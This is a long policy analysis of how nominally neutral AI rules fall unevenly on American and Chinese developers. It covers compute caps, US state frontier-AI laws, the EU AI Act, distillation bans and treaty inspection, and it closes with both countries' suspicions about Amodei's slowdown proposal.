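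That result for the freeze depends on both countries growing at the same rate. If China's largest run would otherwise have grown tenfold a year and America's fivefold, the American lead would have shrunk from ten times to 2.5 times in two years. A freeze would keep it at ten times. An equal percentage cut can also hurt one country more if a useful model takes a minimum amount of computing power to train. Suppose a valuable military or scientific model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Halving both countries' largest runs would put it out of China's reach but leave it well within America's.

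A ceiling on total chips, like a ceiling per run, would restrict the United States before China. If the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, China has 2 million, and both stocks double every year, a ceiling of 28 million per country would stop American growth after one year and Chinese growth after nearly four. Unlike a ceiling per run, it would also restrict companies that never train a large model, since Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories.

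A ceiling on chips would also do little to limit the largest run. Under the same assumptions about time and speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of China's assumed stock. China's chips differ in type and are scattered among many owners, so combining them would not be simple. But CSIS argues that concentration matters more than national totals, and it expects Beijing to pool chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up. If Beijing did so, a Chinese run could reach a per-run ceiling much sooner than past growth would suggest.

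A ceiling on each training run, by contrast, doesn't limit the number of runs. With seven times as many chips, American companies could still do far more experiments below the ceiling and serve far more customers with the results. They would lose their lead in the size of the largest run, but could keep much of their lead in what they learn and sell.

Negotiators setting a cap on chips would also have to decide which country's total each chip counts toward. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, they could be assigned to the country of the owner, the user or the host. Washington would want them counted toward China's total, and Beijing would not. China also could not report smuggled chips without admitting that it had them.

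### How export controls change the date

The 22 months in the example assume that Chinese developers can get enough chips to grow their largest run fivefold a year, which American export controls are meant to prevent. If the controls held that growth to 2.5 times a year, the largest Chinese run would take 39 months to reach the ceiling. If China overcame the chip shortage and its largest run grew tenfold a year, the run would reach the ceiling in 16 months. Under tight controls, Beijing would therefore seem to give up little by signing, since the ceiling would forbid only what Chinese companies could not yet do.

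Washington tightened the controls at least twice in 2026. In May, it extended its licensing to Chinese-owned buyers, including their subsidiaries in other countries, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a venture investor's analysis. In November, it acted against Chinese use of American chips in third countries. But it has also loosened the controls. Epoch reported in April that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China, a stronger chip than the H20 it had previously sold there. If Washington loosened the controls after signing a treaty, Chinese runs would reach the cap sooner, and it would restrict China more.

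Chinese chip production could have the same effect without any decision in Washington. In 2025, after Nvidia's official exports paused, Huawei overtook it as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. According to the minutes, Liang described Huawei's newest system as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and said its main problem was limited production. Those systems each combine many chips. For single chips, he reportedly gave a ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip, though Xataka notes that he did not say what kind of work he meant.

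The chip shortage looks likely to last for some time. Wing estimates that a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, limits Huawei's 2026 output to about 250,000–300,000 chips of its older 910C class. Liang reportedly calculated that one model on the largest American scale would take 200,000 of the newer 950s. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks.

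If chips became plentiful, electricity would favour China. In 2025 it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, against 54 in the United States, according to SAN. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that this build-out could help narrow the gap in AI. China could then fill new data centres quickly, and a cap that had not constrained it for years would begin to do so.

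### A draft with a much lower limit

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Articles II and IV set limits far below 10^27.

| Total FLOP | What the draft requires |
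|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No oversight |
| Above 10^22 | Developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^23 | Ban, if the run further trains a model that existed before the treaty |
| Above 10^24 | Ban on all training runs |

At their rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations (FLOP) in about 28 hours. Developers in both countries had passed that limit before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if an international technical body authorises them.

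The limit is 95% below the largest Chinese run that ChinaTalk reported, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 99.8% below the illustrative American run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft would bind both countries on the day it took effect, but the United States would have to make the larger cut. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

The United States might keep more of that lead than this suggests. Article IV bans new training above the limit but does not require anyone to delete existing models. An American company could keep running a strong closed model it had already built, while a Chinese competitor could not train one as strong. A Chinese developer could try to catch up through distillation within the limit, but any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

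Under the draft, either country could also block an increase in the limit. The technical body can propose changes to the thresholds, and its head can make urgent changes that last thirty days, but longer changes need the consent of a council whose initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues also want all but the smallest clusters of chips to be in declared facilities, which raises the separate problem of inspecting data centres.

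### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a run at a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^27 FLOP to train today. In under three years, a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match the largest Chinese run of 2026, and in under six it would match the illustrative American run. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to a 2024 estimate they cite.

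As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on FLOP becomes a looser limit on capability every year. Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule, but after enough reductions they would be regulating ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues instead propose banning research that makes general AI models more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

Without such a ban, a common ceiling would shift competition from chips to methods, where Chinese developers might do well. DeepSeek claims to have achieved comparable results with a twentieth of the computing power, which would make it a formidable rival under any ceiling. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim, however, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which require chips. Liang reportedly blamed the shortage of computing power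 for China's gap in talent as well as in models. The country with more chips would probably keep finding improvements faster, though each might give it an advantage only until its rivals learned of it.

### Does a cap help the country behind?

CSIS's account of export controls can be used to argue that a cap would favour China. According to CSIS, China can in the near term combine smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and domestic ones into clusters as large as current American ones. That approach fails once a single model takes millions of chips, which CSIS expects by 2030 if current trends continue. On this view, the controls work only if training runs keep growing. A cap near the size of today's largest runs would stop that growth before China's approach failed, and the United States would give up the result the controls were meant to achieve.

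Advocates of a cap can reply that a low enough ceiling would limit both countries. In the illustrative example, a ceiling above 5 × 10^26 FLOP would limit neither country when the agreement is signed, one between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 would limit only the United States, and one below 5 × 10^25 would limit both. At 10^25, the United States would have to shrink its largest run by 98% and China by 80%. That answers the complaint that China would sacrifice nothing, but a government that wants to stay ahead would still object to both countries ending up with the same limit.

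To persuade such a government, an advocate has to argue that its lead is worth less than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they think superintelligence is so dangerous that neither country should want to build it first. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind. If the lead is that short and shrinking, a ceiling would take away little that Washington wouldn't soon lose anyway. But if CSIS is right that the chip shortage will hurt China more as models grow, the lead would widen, and Washington would give up a great deal by accepting a ceiling.

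Whether a cap would appeal to Beijing also depends on how long it expects China's chip shortage to last. If it expects a long shortage, it would gain from a cap that held the United States back while China caught up. If it expects Huawei's factories to end the shortage within a few years, with ample electricity ready for the new chips, accepting a cap would mean giving up the chance to overtake the United States.

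## Which other uniform AI rules fall unevenly?

Release limits and compute caps remain proposals, but several governments already regulate AI developers under rules that name no country. California, New York and Illinois have laws for companies that train the largest models, the European Union has its AI Act, and China has rules for chatbots and similar services. Each applies under different conditions, which largely determine whether it covers American or Chinese companies. The table compares these laws with three rules that are still plans or proposals, as they would apply to the developers operating in late 2026.

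| Rule | Trigger | Developers it catches | Developers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The largest American developers | Chinese developers so far; companies that build on others' models |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | The largest American and Chinese developers | Developers of smaller models, especially open ones |
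| China's generative AI rules | Serving the public in mainland China | Chinese chatbot companies | American companies that stay away; Chinese ones that serve only foreigners |
| Planned US testing (voluntary) | Closed model with leading cyber abilities | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Every open-weight developer |
| Resident evaluators | Likelihood of doing forbidden research | Leading developers in both countries | Laboratories that nobody has declared |
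| Ban on distillation | Training on a competitor's outputs | Companies that are behind, mostly Chinese | Leaders that distil only their own models |

### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has two thresholds. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same thresholds, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* by the law firm Morrison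 Foerster, and the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois.

The laws apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means practically every major developer in the world.

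For now, though, the compute threshold separates the two countries' developers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest Chinese runs that ChinaTalk found in October 2026 had used a fifth of the threshold amount. Chinese runs would reach the threshold in a year if they grew fivefold annually, as in the earlier illustration of a cap, or in about 21 months if they grew 2.5-fold annually.

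The revenue threshold would then affect Chinese companies differently. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi earn far more than $500 million from shopping, advertising and phones, so they would face the full set of duties with their first model above 10^26 FLOP. A start-up such as Moonshot would face them only if its own group earned that much.

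California's legislators wrote into the law that they wanted to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Size is a plausible measure of risk, and nothing in the text suggests that they were thinking about China. But from 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier. If the threshold rises with the largest models, companies that stay a year or two behind could remain exempt indefinitely.

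The laws also leave a gap, because a Chinese model can reach American customers through an American company without its developer or that company having to file anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

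This unevenness matters less than it might because the duties are fairly light. California's legislators noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety plans, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### Europe's lower threshold and China's service rules

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold ten times lower. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer also has to test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

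The largest Chinese models, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, are subject to Europe's strictest duties but none of California's. Both laws count the same operations and ignore nationality, so the difference comes entirely from the compute thresholds that legislators chose.

The Act also exempts developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence from writing the technical documentation that closed developers owe to regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic risk, so an open developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the documentation and the safety duties together, while a closed developer adds only the safety duties. Chinese companies are the most likely to take on both sets of duties at once.

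China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to any provider, of any size, Chinese or foreign, that offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all services must respect "core socialist values". A company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

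OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese companies carry nearly all the burden of the censorship duties there. If those duties keep the American companies out, those companies lose access to an enormous market. But the duties have no effect on them if they would stay out anyway, either because they don't want their models used there or because the US government doesn't.

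### Testing before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told American AI companies at a closed White House meeting that the programme would leave out their Chinese competitors' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026), citing two sources, described an exemption for open-weight models in general. Yicai, citing Xinhua, reported that American open-weight models were exempt too, and that the government wanted to test only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. The framework's exact wording is uncertain because it was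 unpublished at the time, and Bloomberg's sources said it might stay private.

According to these accounts, the exemption depends on how a developer releases its model. It helps Chinese companies most, though OpenAI's gpt-oss would also have qualified. A treaty clause against publishing weights would also depend on how a developer releases its model, but it would burden Chinese companies most.

The exemption could affect the American lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If a review delayed every American release by two months and no Chinese release, the average lead at release would shrink to five months. It would stay at seven if the review delayed both countries' models equally. The real loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers can't distil an American model until they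 can use it, so a delay to American releases could delay theirs as well.

Testing models alone may also miss much of the danger. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an AI agent's permissions. A rule requiring tests of whole systems would fall on whoever runs the agent. If an American company built an agent on Kimi K3, that company, not Moonshot, would have to pass the test. The burden could be considerable, because seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese open-weight models in August, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

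### Evaluators inside laboratories

Illinois requires more outside scrutiny than the other two states. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before the governor signed it, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show the auditor unredacted documents.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a laboratory would see more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists full-time auditors among 28 ways to check compliance with a treaty that restricts AI research. An international body would place them in companies likely to do the forbidden work, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, as it has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

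If each company had to pay for a similar team, the cost would be a heavier burden for smaller companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. As a share of compute spending, the same bill would therefore be, on average, at least twenty times as large for those two as for Anthropic.

Loss of secrecy might matter more than money. Closed developers have more trade secrets to lose than DeepSeek, which already publishes its weights and many of its methods. But an evaluator at a Chinese company could also see its chips and training data. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips illegally and of improperly distilling American models. A resident evaluator could help confirm or refute both charges. Scher also suggests having software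 review a company's code and report only possible violations. That would protect a lawful company's trade secrets in either country, but would still expose violations.

### Bans on distillation

A ban on distilling competitors' models burdens a developer only if some competitor has a model worth learning from. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American, so Chinese developers have had the most to gain from distilling competitors' models. The ban would still let a leading American laboratory distill its own large model into a smaller, cheaper one. It would restrict American companies that are behind as well as Chinese ones, though most of those American companies have more chips to compensate.

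If the ban covered only unauthorised distillation, the imbalance would be greater. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, while DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation. An American start-up could therefore train on R1's outputs with permission, but a Chinese one could not do the same with Claude's. China's claim that American companies distil Chinese models would also be harder to prove, because a closed developer can search its records for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, while an open developer has no records when other people run its model on their own machines.

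There is still a reason for a ban that doesn't depend on which country either company comes from. If a competitor can cheaply copy the results of an expensive training run, the developer that paid for it loses part of its reward.

New York nearly regulated leaders and followers in one law. According to A&O Shearman, the first version of the RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or one that its developer distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. DeepSeek has put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so the distillation test could have covered quite cheap models. Most small companies would still have been exempt, because the law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible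 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text and replaced it with a definition that does not mention distillation.

### Do size triggers catch Americans and release triggers catch Chinese?

The state laws and a distillation ban fit well with a pattern in which triggers based on size catch American companies, while triggers based on how a model is released or on learning from others catch Chinese ones. Several other rules don't fit this pattern.

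Beijing's draft export rule has a parameter threshold as well as a compute threshold, and a few Chinese models had already met the first when none had met the second. An international rule that measured size in parameters could cover Chinese developers that a compute threshold misses. The EU covers them with a lower compute threshold.

The August testing plan doesn't fit the other half of the pattern, because it applies based on how a model is released and catches American companies. China's service rules depend on neither size nor release, and they mostly burden Chinese companies.

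A more dependable way to predict who a rule will burden is to ask who does more of the activity its trigger measures, and whether the rule restricts or exempts that activity. The answer could still change within a few years. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, American companies would gain more from distillation, and US officials might be less eager to ban it.

### Inspection

Any treaty limiting AI would need a way for each country to check on the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. A duty to open AI data centres to inspectors can apply to both countries in the same words, but American companies have far more to open. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Americans would own about thirteen of every fourteen chips to inspect. Some of those chips are in third countries, which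 would also have to admit the inspectors.

Inspectors might have to visit small sites too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that developers will be able to split one training run among many data centres. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could then do the work of one site with 100,000. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could probably hide it. If all the chips in Epoch AI's count were divided into sites of 5,000, the five largest American operators would have about 2,800 sites and Chinese companies about 220.

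Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical agreement whose burden falls almost entirely on the United States. In their story, an American company working with the government builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build a far more capable one, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments make a "mostly one-directional" agreement that lets China verify that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring applies mainly to the United States because China has so few chips. China might even receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

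The report presents this as a plausible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Washington signs only under threat of nuclear war, so the story is weak evidence that an American government would accept such terms in calmer conditions. It does show how much of the inspection could fall on one country simply because it was ahead.

Inspection arguably burdens a secretive state more, however, because outsiders know less about it to begin with. Epoch AI's figures give this argument some support. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but attributed 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Counting chips at Google would mostly confirm an existing estimate, while counting them in China could reveal which companies had them, where they kept them and how many had arrived despite American export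 controls. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty costs out of their analysis, so they offer no way to weigh this loss of secrecy against the larger number of American sites.

Both arguments may be right, because different methods of inspection expose different secrets. Counting chips and installing cameras would reveal locations and quantities, which China probably guards more closely. Checking what the chips are doing can expose code and customers' data, and American companies have more of both to protect. Scher and Thiergart describe ways to reduce each kind of exposure. Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world could verify its location, and might reveal only the general area. Inspectors could also restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not join a large training run. This would require physical access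 to the data centre but no access to code.

Most of the methods in the report would need years of development. Until then, inspectors would need more access to make up for the missing technology, which would place a greater burden on both countries. The balance between the two would also depend on how many sites were monitored. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, if developments were favourable, monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough, and most of those probably belong to American companies. They think inspectors would more likely have to monitor much more computing power over time, in which case Beijing would have to open sites that outsiders have never located.

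## Why does each country see the same neutral rule as tilted against it?

Chinese critics of a shared slowdown in AI expect it to keep the United States ahead, while American critics expect it to let China catch up. Both have reasons, but they disagree about who would obey a limit and what else Washington would do to China while it lasted. Much of the argument in late 2026 concerned an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September, twelve days before the presidents' summit.

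### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

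The first two steps require nothing of Chinese developers, but other parts of the essay are about holding them back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries.

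Amodei combines these requests with a slowdown because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead before projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. According to Global Times, he expected his measures to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also backed three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as his answer to worries about China.

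### The suspicion in China

To many Chinese readers, the slowdown and the restrictions looked like one policy, under which everyone would accept limits in the name of safety and the United States would keep the lead that its years of restricting China's chips had helped create. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing AI globally will require China's cooperation while wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, said Beijing would ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

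The official response was fairly restrained. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. State newspapers were harsher. KPBS reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. China Daily described the essay and other American companies' support for it as "a coordinated play" to slow China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes China Daily's comparison of the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". But the evidence for coordination against China is thin. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis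 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the essay in general terms without addressing what it said about China.

Some accounts also cite the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan presents this as a reply to Amodei's essay, but Global Times dates it to the previous Wednesday, when the ministry was answering American accusations of distillation. The ministry already believed that Washington wanted to monopolise computing power before Amodei made his proposal.

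History gives some support to the Chinese belief that a compute cap would be tilted against China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of regulating AI through the chips it needs. Advocates of a compute cap rely on the same idea. Chinese officials therefore already know limits on computing power as something Washington imposes on China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, has said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap.

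Several Chinese critics also see a commercial motive. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and that Amodei wants to protect the company's advantage. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

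Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond the state press. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found overwhelmingly supportive comments on Chinese technology forums, and concluded that the Chinese engineers closest to the American AI community are starting to see it as driven only by hostility to China.

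A commercial motive doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger, and Anthropic is not the American government. Trump attacked the essay. The experts Qi interviewed answer that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. But people who see containment in both positions can't tell a sincere proposal for limits from a cynical one.

Some prominent people and institutions in China also want limits on AI. Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control. China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, has warned that AI may develop beyond human control and needs monitoring. China Daily ended its attack on Amodei by urging cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, thinks AI companies have reason to exaggerate the danger,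 but he told Global Times that humans should keep ultimate control of AI "regardless of who develops it". Huang Li's proposed list of models that nobody may publish would go further, and would restrict Chinese companies first.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also fears advanced AI, but in American hands. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could use it to find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure, and TVN24 reports that he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.

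### The suspicion in the United States

American opponents of limits believe that whoever is ahead in AI will gain a lasting advantage. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Bessent, who leads the American side in the dialogue with Beijing, has said that China would not pause. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

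Papers from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, contain two separate arguments against limits. One is that slowing everyone helps the country that is behind, and the other is that China would not comply. The first would hold even if both governments were honest, because a leader that stops at a ceiling gives its rival time to reach it. It would not apply to a freeze, which an honest China could not use to catch up, but the objection about compliance still would.

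In the earlier illustration of a compute cap, the largest American run is ten times the largest Chinese one, and both grow fivefold a year. Under those assumptions, a freeze would preserve the American lead, as Chinese critics expect, while a ceiling that both countries obey would end it within a few years, as American critics expect. If only the United States obeyed the ceiling, China would catch up after 22 months and then move ahead.

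The worry that China might not comply is reasonable, because outsiders know little about who owns its chips. A whistleblower or journalist would have a fair chance of exposing an American company that broke the rules. Beijing could more easily hide a forbidden training run, and Washington might learn of it only when the model appeared. Amodei shares the worry, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

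The claim that limits help the follower is weaker for a modest slowdown than for a permanent ceiling. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Chinese developers distil American models, copy methods American companies have already proved, and buy similar training data more cheaply. A six-month delay to American releases would therefore delay Chinese releases too, and the gap might barely change.

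ChinaTalk also argues that a developer that gives up some compute loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold lead is worth about 17 months of growth (log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years), and an American company that gave up half its compute would lose about five months. On this analysis, the United States could regulate its own developers without any agreement with China. The estimates could be wrong, and the argument is weaker for a ceiling that lasts for years, because Chinese developers would eventually reach it on their own.

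American warnings about China can have commercial motives too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and linking to his five-point plan. The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of a Chinese victory in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. If Xiao is right to discount Amodei's views because of his company's interests, the same reasoning applies to companies that say the US can't regulate AI because of competition from China.

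Some Americans would accept limits if China accepted them too. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, makes a slowdown conditional on "reciprocal Chinese restraint". *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) favours a mutual agreement and argues that China will never sign one that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip to get China to agree.

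### Unwelcome effect or hostile purpose?

Neither suspicion proves that anyone drafted a rule to hurt the other country. Trade tribunals have their own ways of inferring purpose, but a negotiator mostly has to judge by conduct. Motives are also often mixed. Amodei fears AI and also wants America to lead, and a negotiator won't get very far by trying to decide which is his real purpose. It is more useful to ask whether he would still want a particular rule if fear of AI were his only motive.

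If a proposer combines a neutral rule with rules based on origin, that is some evidence that the neutral rule is also aimed at a particular country. The American record gives Beijing plenty of grounds for suspicion. Washington has chip controls, it removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies in October 2026, and some American bans apply only to Chinese models. In November it moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries, a step Amodei had asked for in September.

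Some of these measures matter more than others. The US government can keep a Chinese chatbot off its own computers for fear of espionage and still offer China a fair limit on training runs. Chip controls are different because they change how such a limit affects each country. If Washington proposed a freeze on compute while the controls were keeping Chinese training runs smaller, the freeze would preserve a gap that Washington had helped create.

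Open discrimination can also be evidence against a hidden purpose, since a government that already restricts China by name has less need for a disguised rule. A ban on open-weight models could have been such a rule, because it would have hurt the Chinese competitors that Xiao says Amodei wants to hold back and need not have mentioned China. Amodei rejected the ban in July 2026, saying that it "would not address my most serious national security concerns", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He still wanted a crackdown on distillation, which would protect Anthropic from some of the same competitors.

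Washington's policy has been less consistent than Amodei's proposals or Beijing's description of it. Before the September summit, Trump was willing to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and his administration had held back from sanctions over distillation. Beijing also uses origin-based pressure. NDTV reports that China could further restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers depend on.

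A negotiator can also ask whether the proposer would accept the same rule if the two countries changed places. Suppose China were seven months ahead and proposed a worldwide slowdown while blocking American access to essential hardware. Amodei would be unlikely to agree, since he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has also written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". This position is consistent if one believes that the two political systems would use AI very differently. But it makes his whole package depend on who is ahead, and no Chinese government could accept that reason for it.

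The other American argument, that limits help whichever country is behind, is also hard to sustain when the countries' positions are reversed. It implies that Beijing should want limits now and that Washington would want them as soon as it lost its lead. China's hostile reaction to Amodei's proposal seems to count against the argument, but he had offered a slowdown together with chip controls. Beijing might respond differently to a plain ceiling with the controls relaxed.

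Either country would have reason to want a rule requiring human control of dangerous systems, whether it was ahead or behind in AI. The same is true of a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. Agreeing on the purpose of these rules would not settle which country has to do more to comply.

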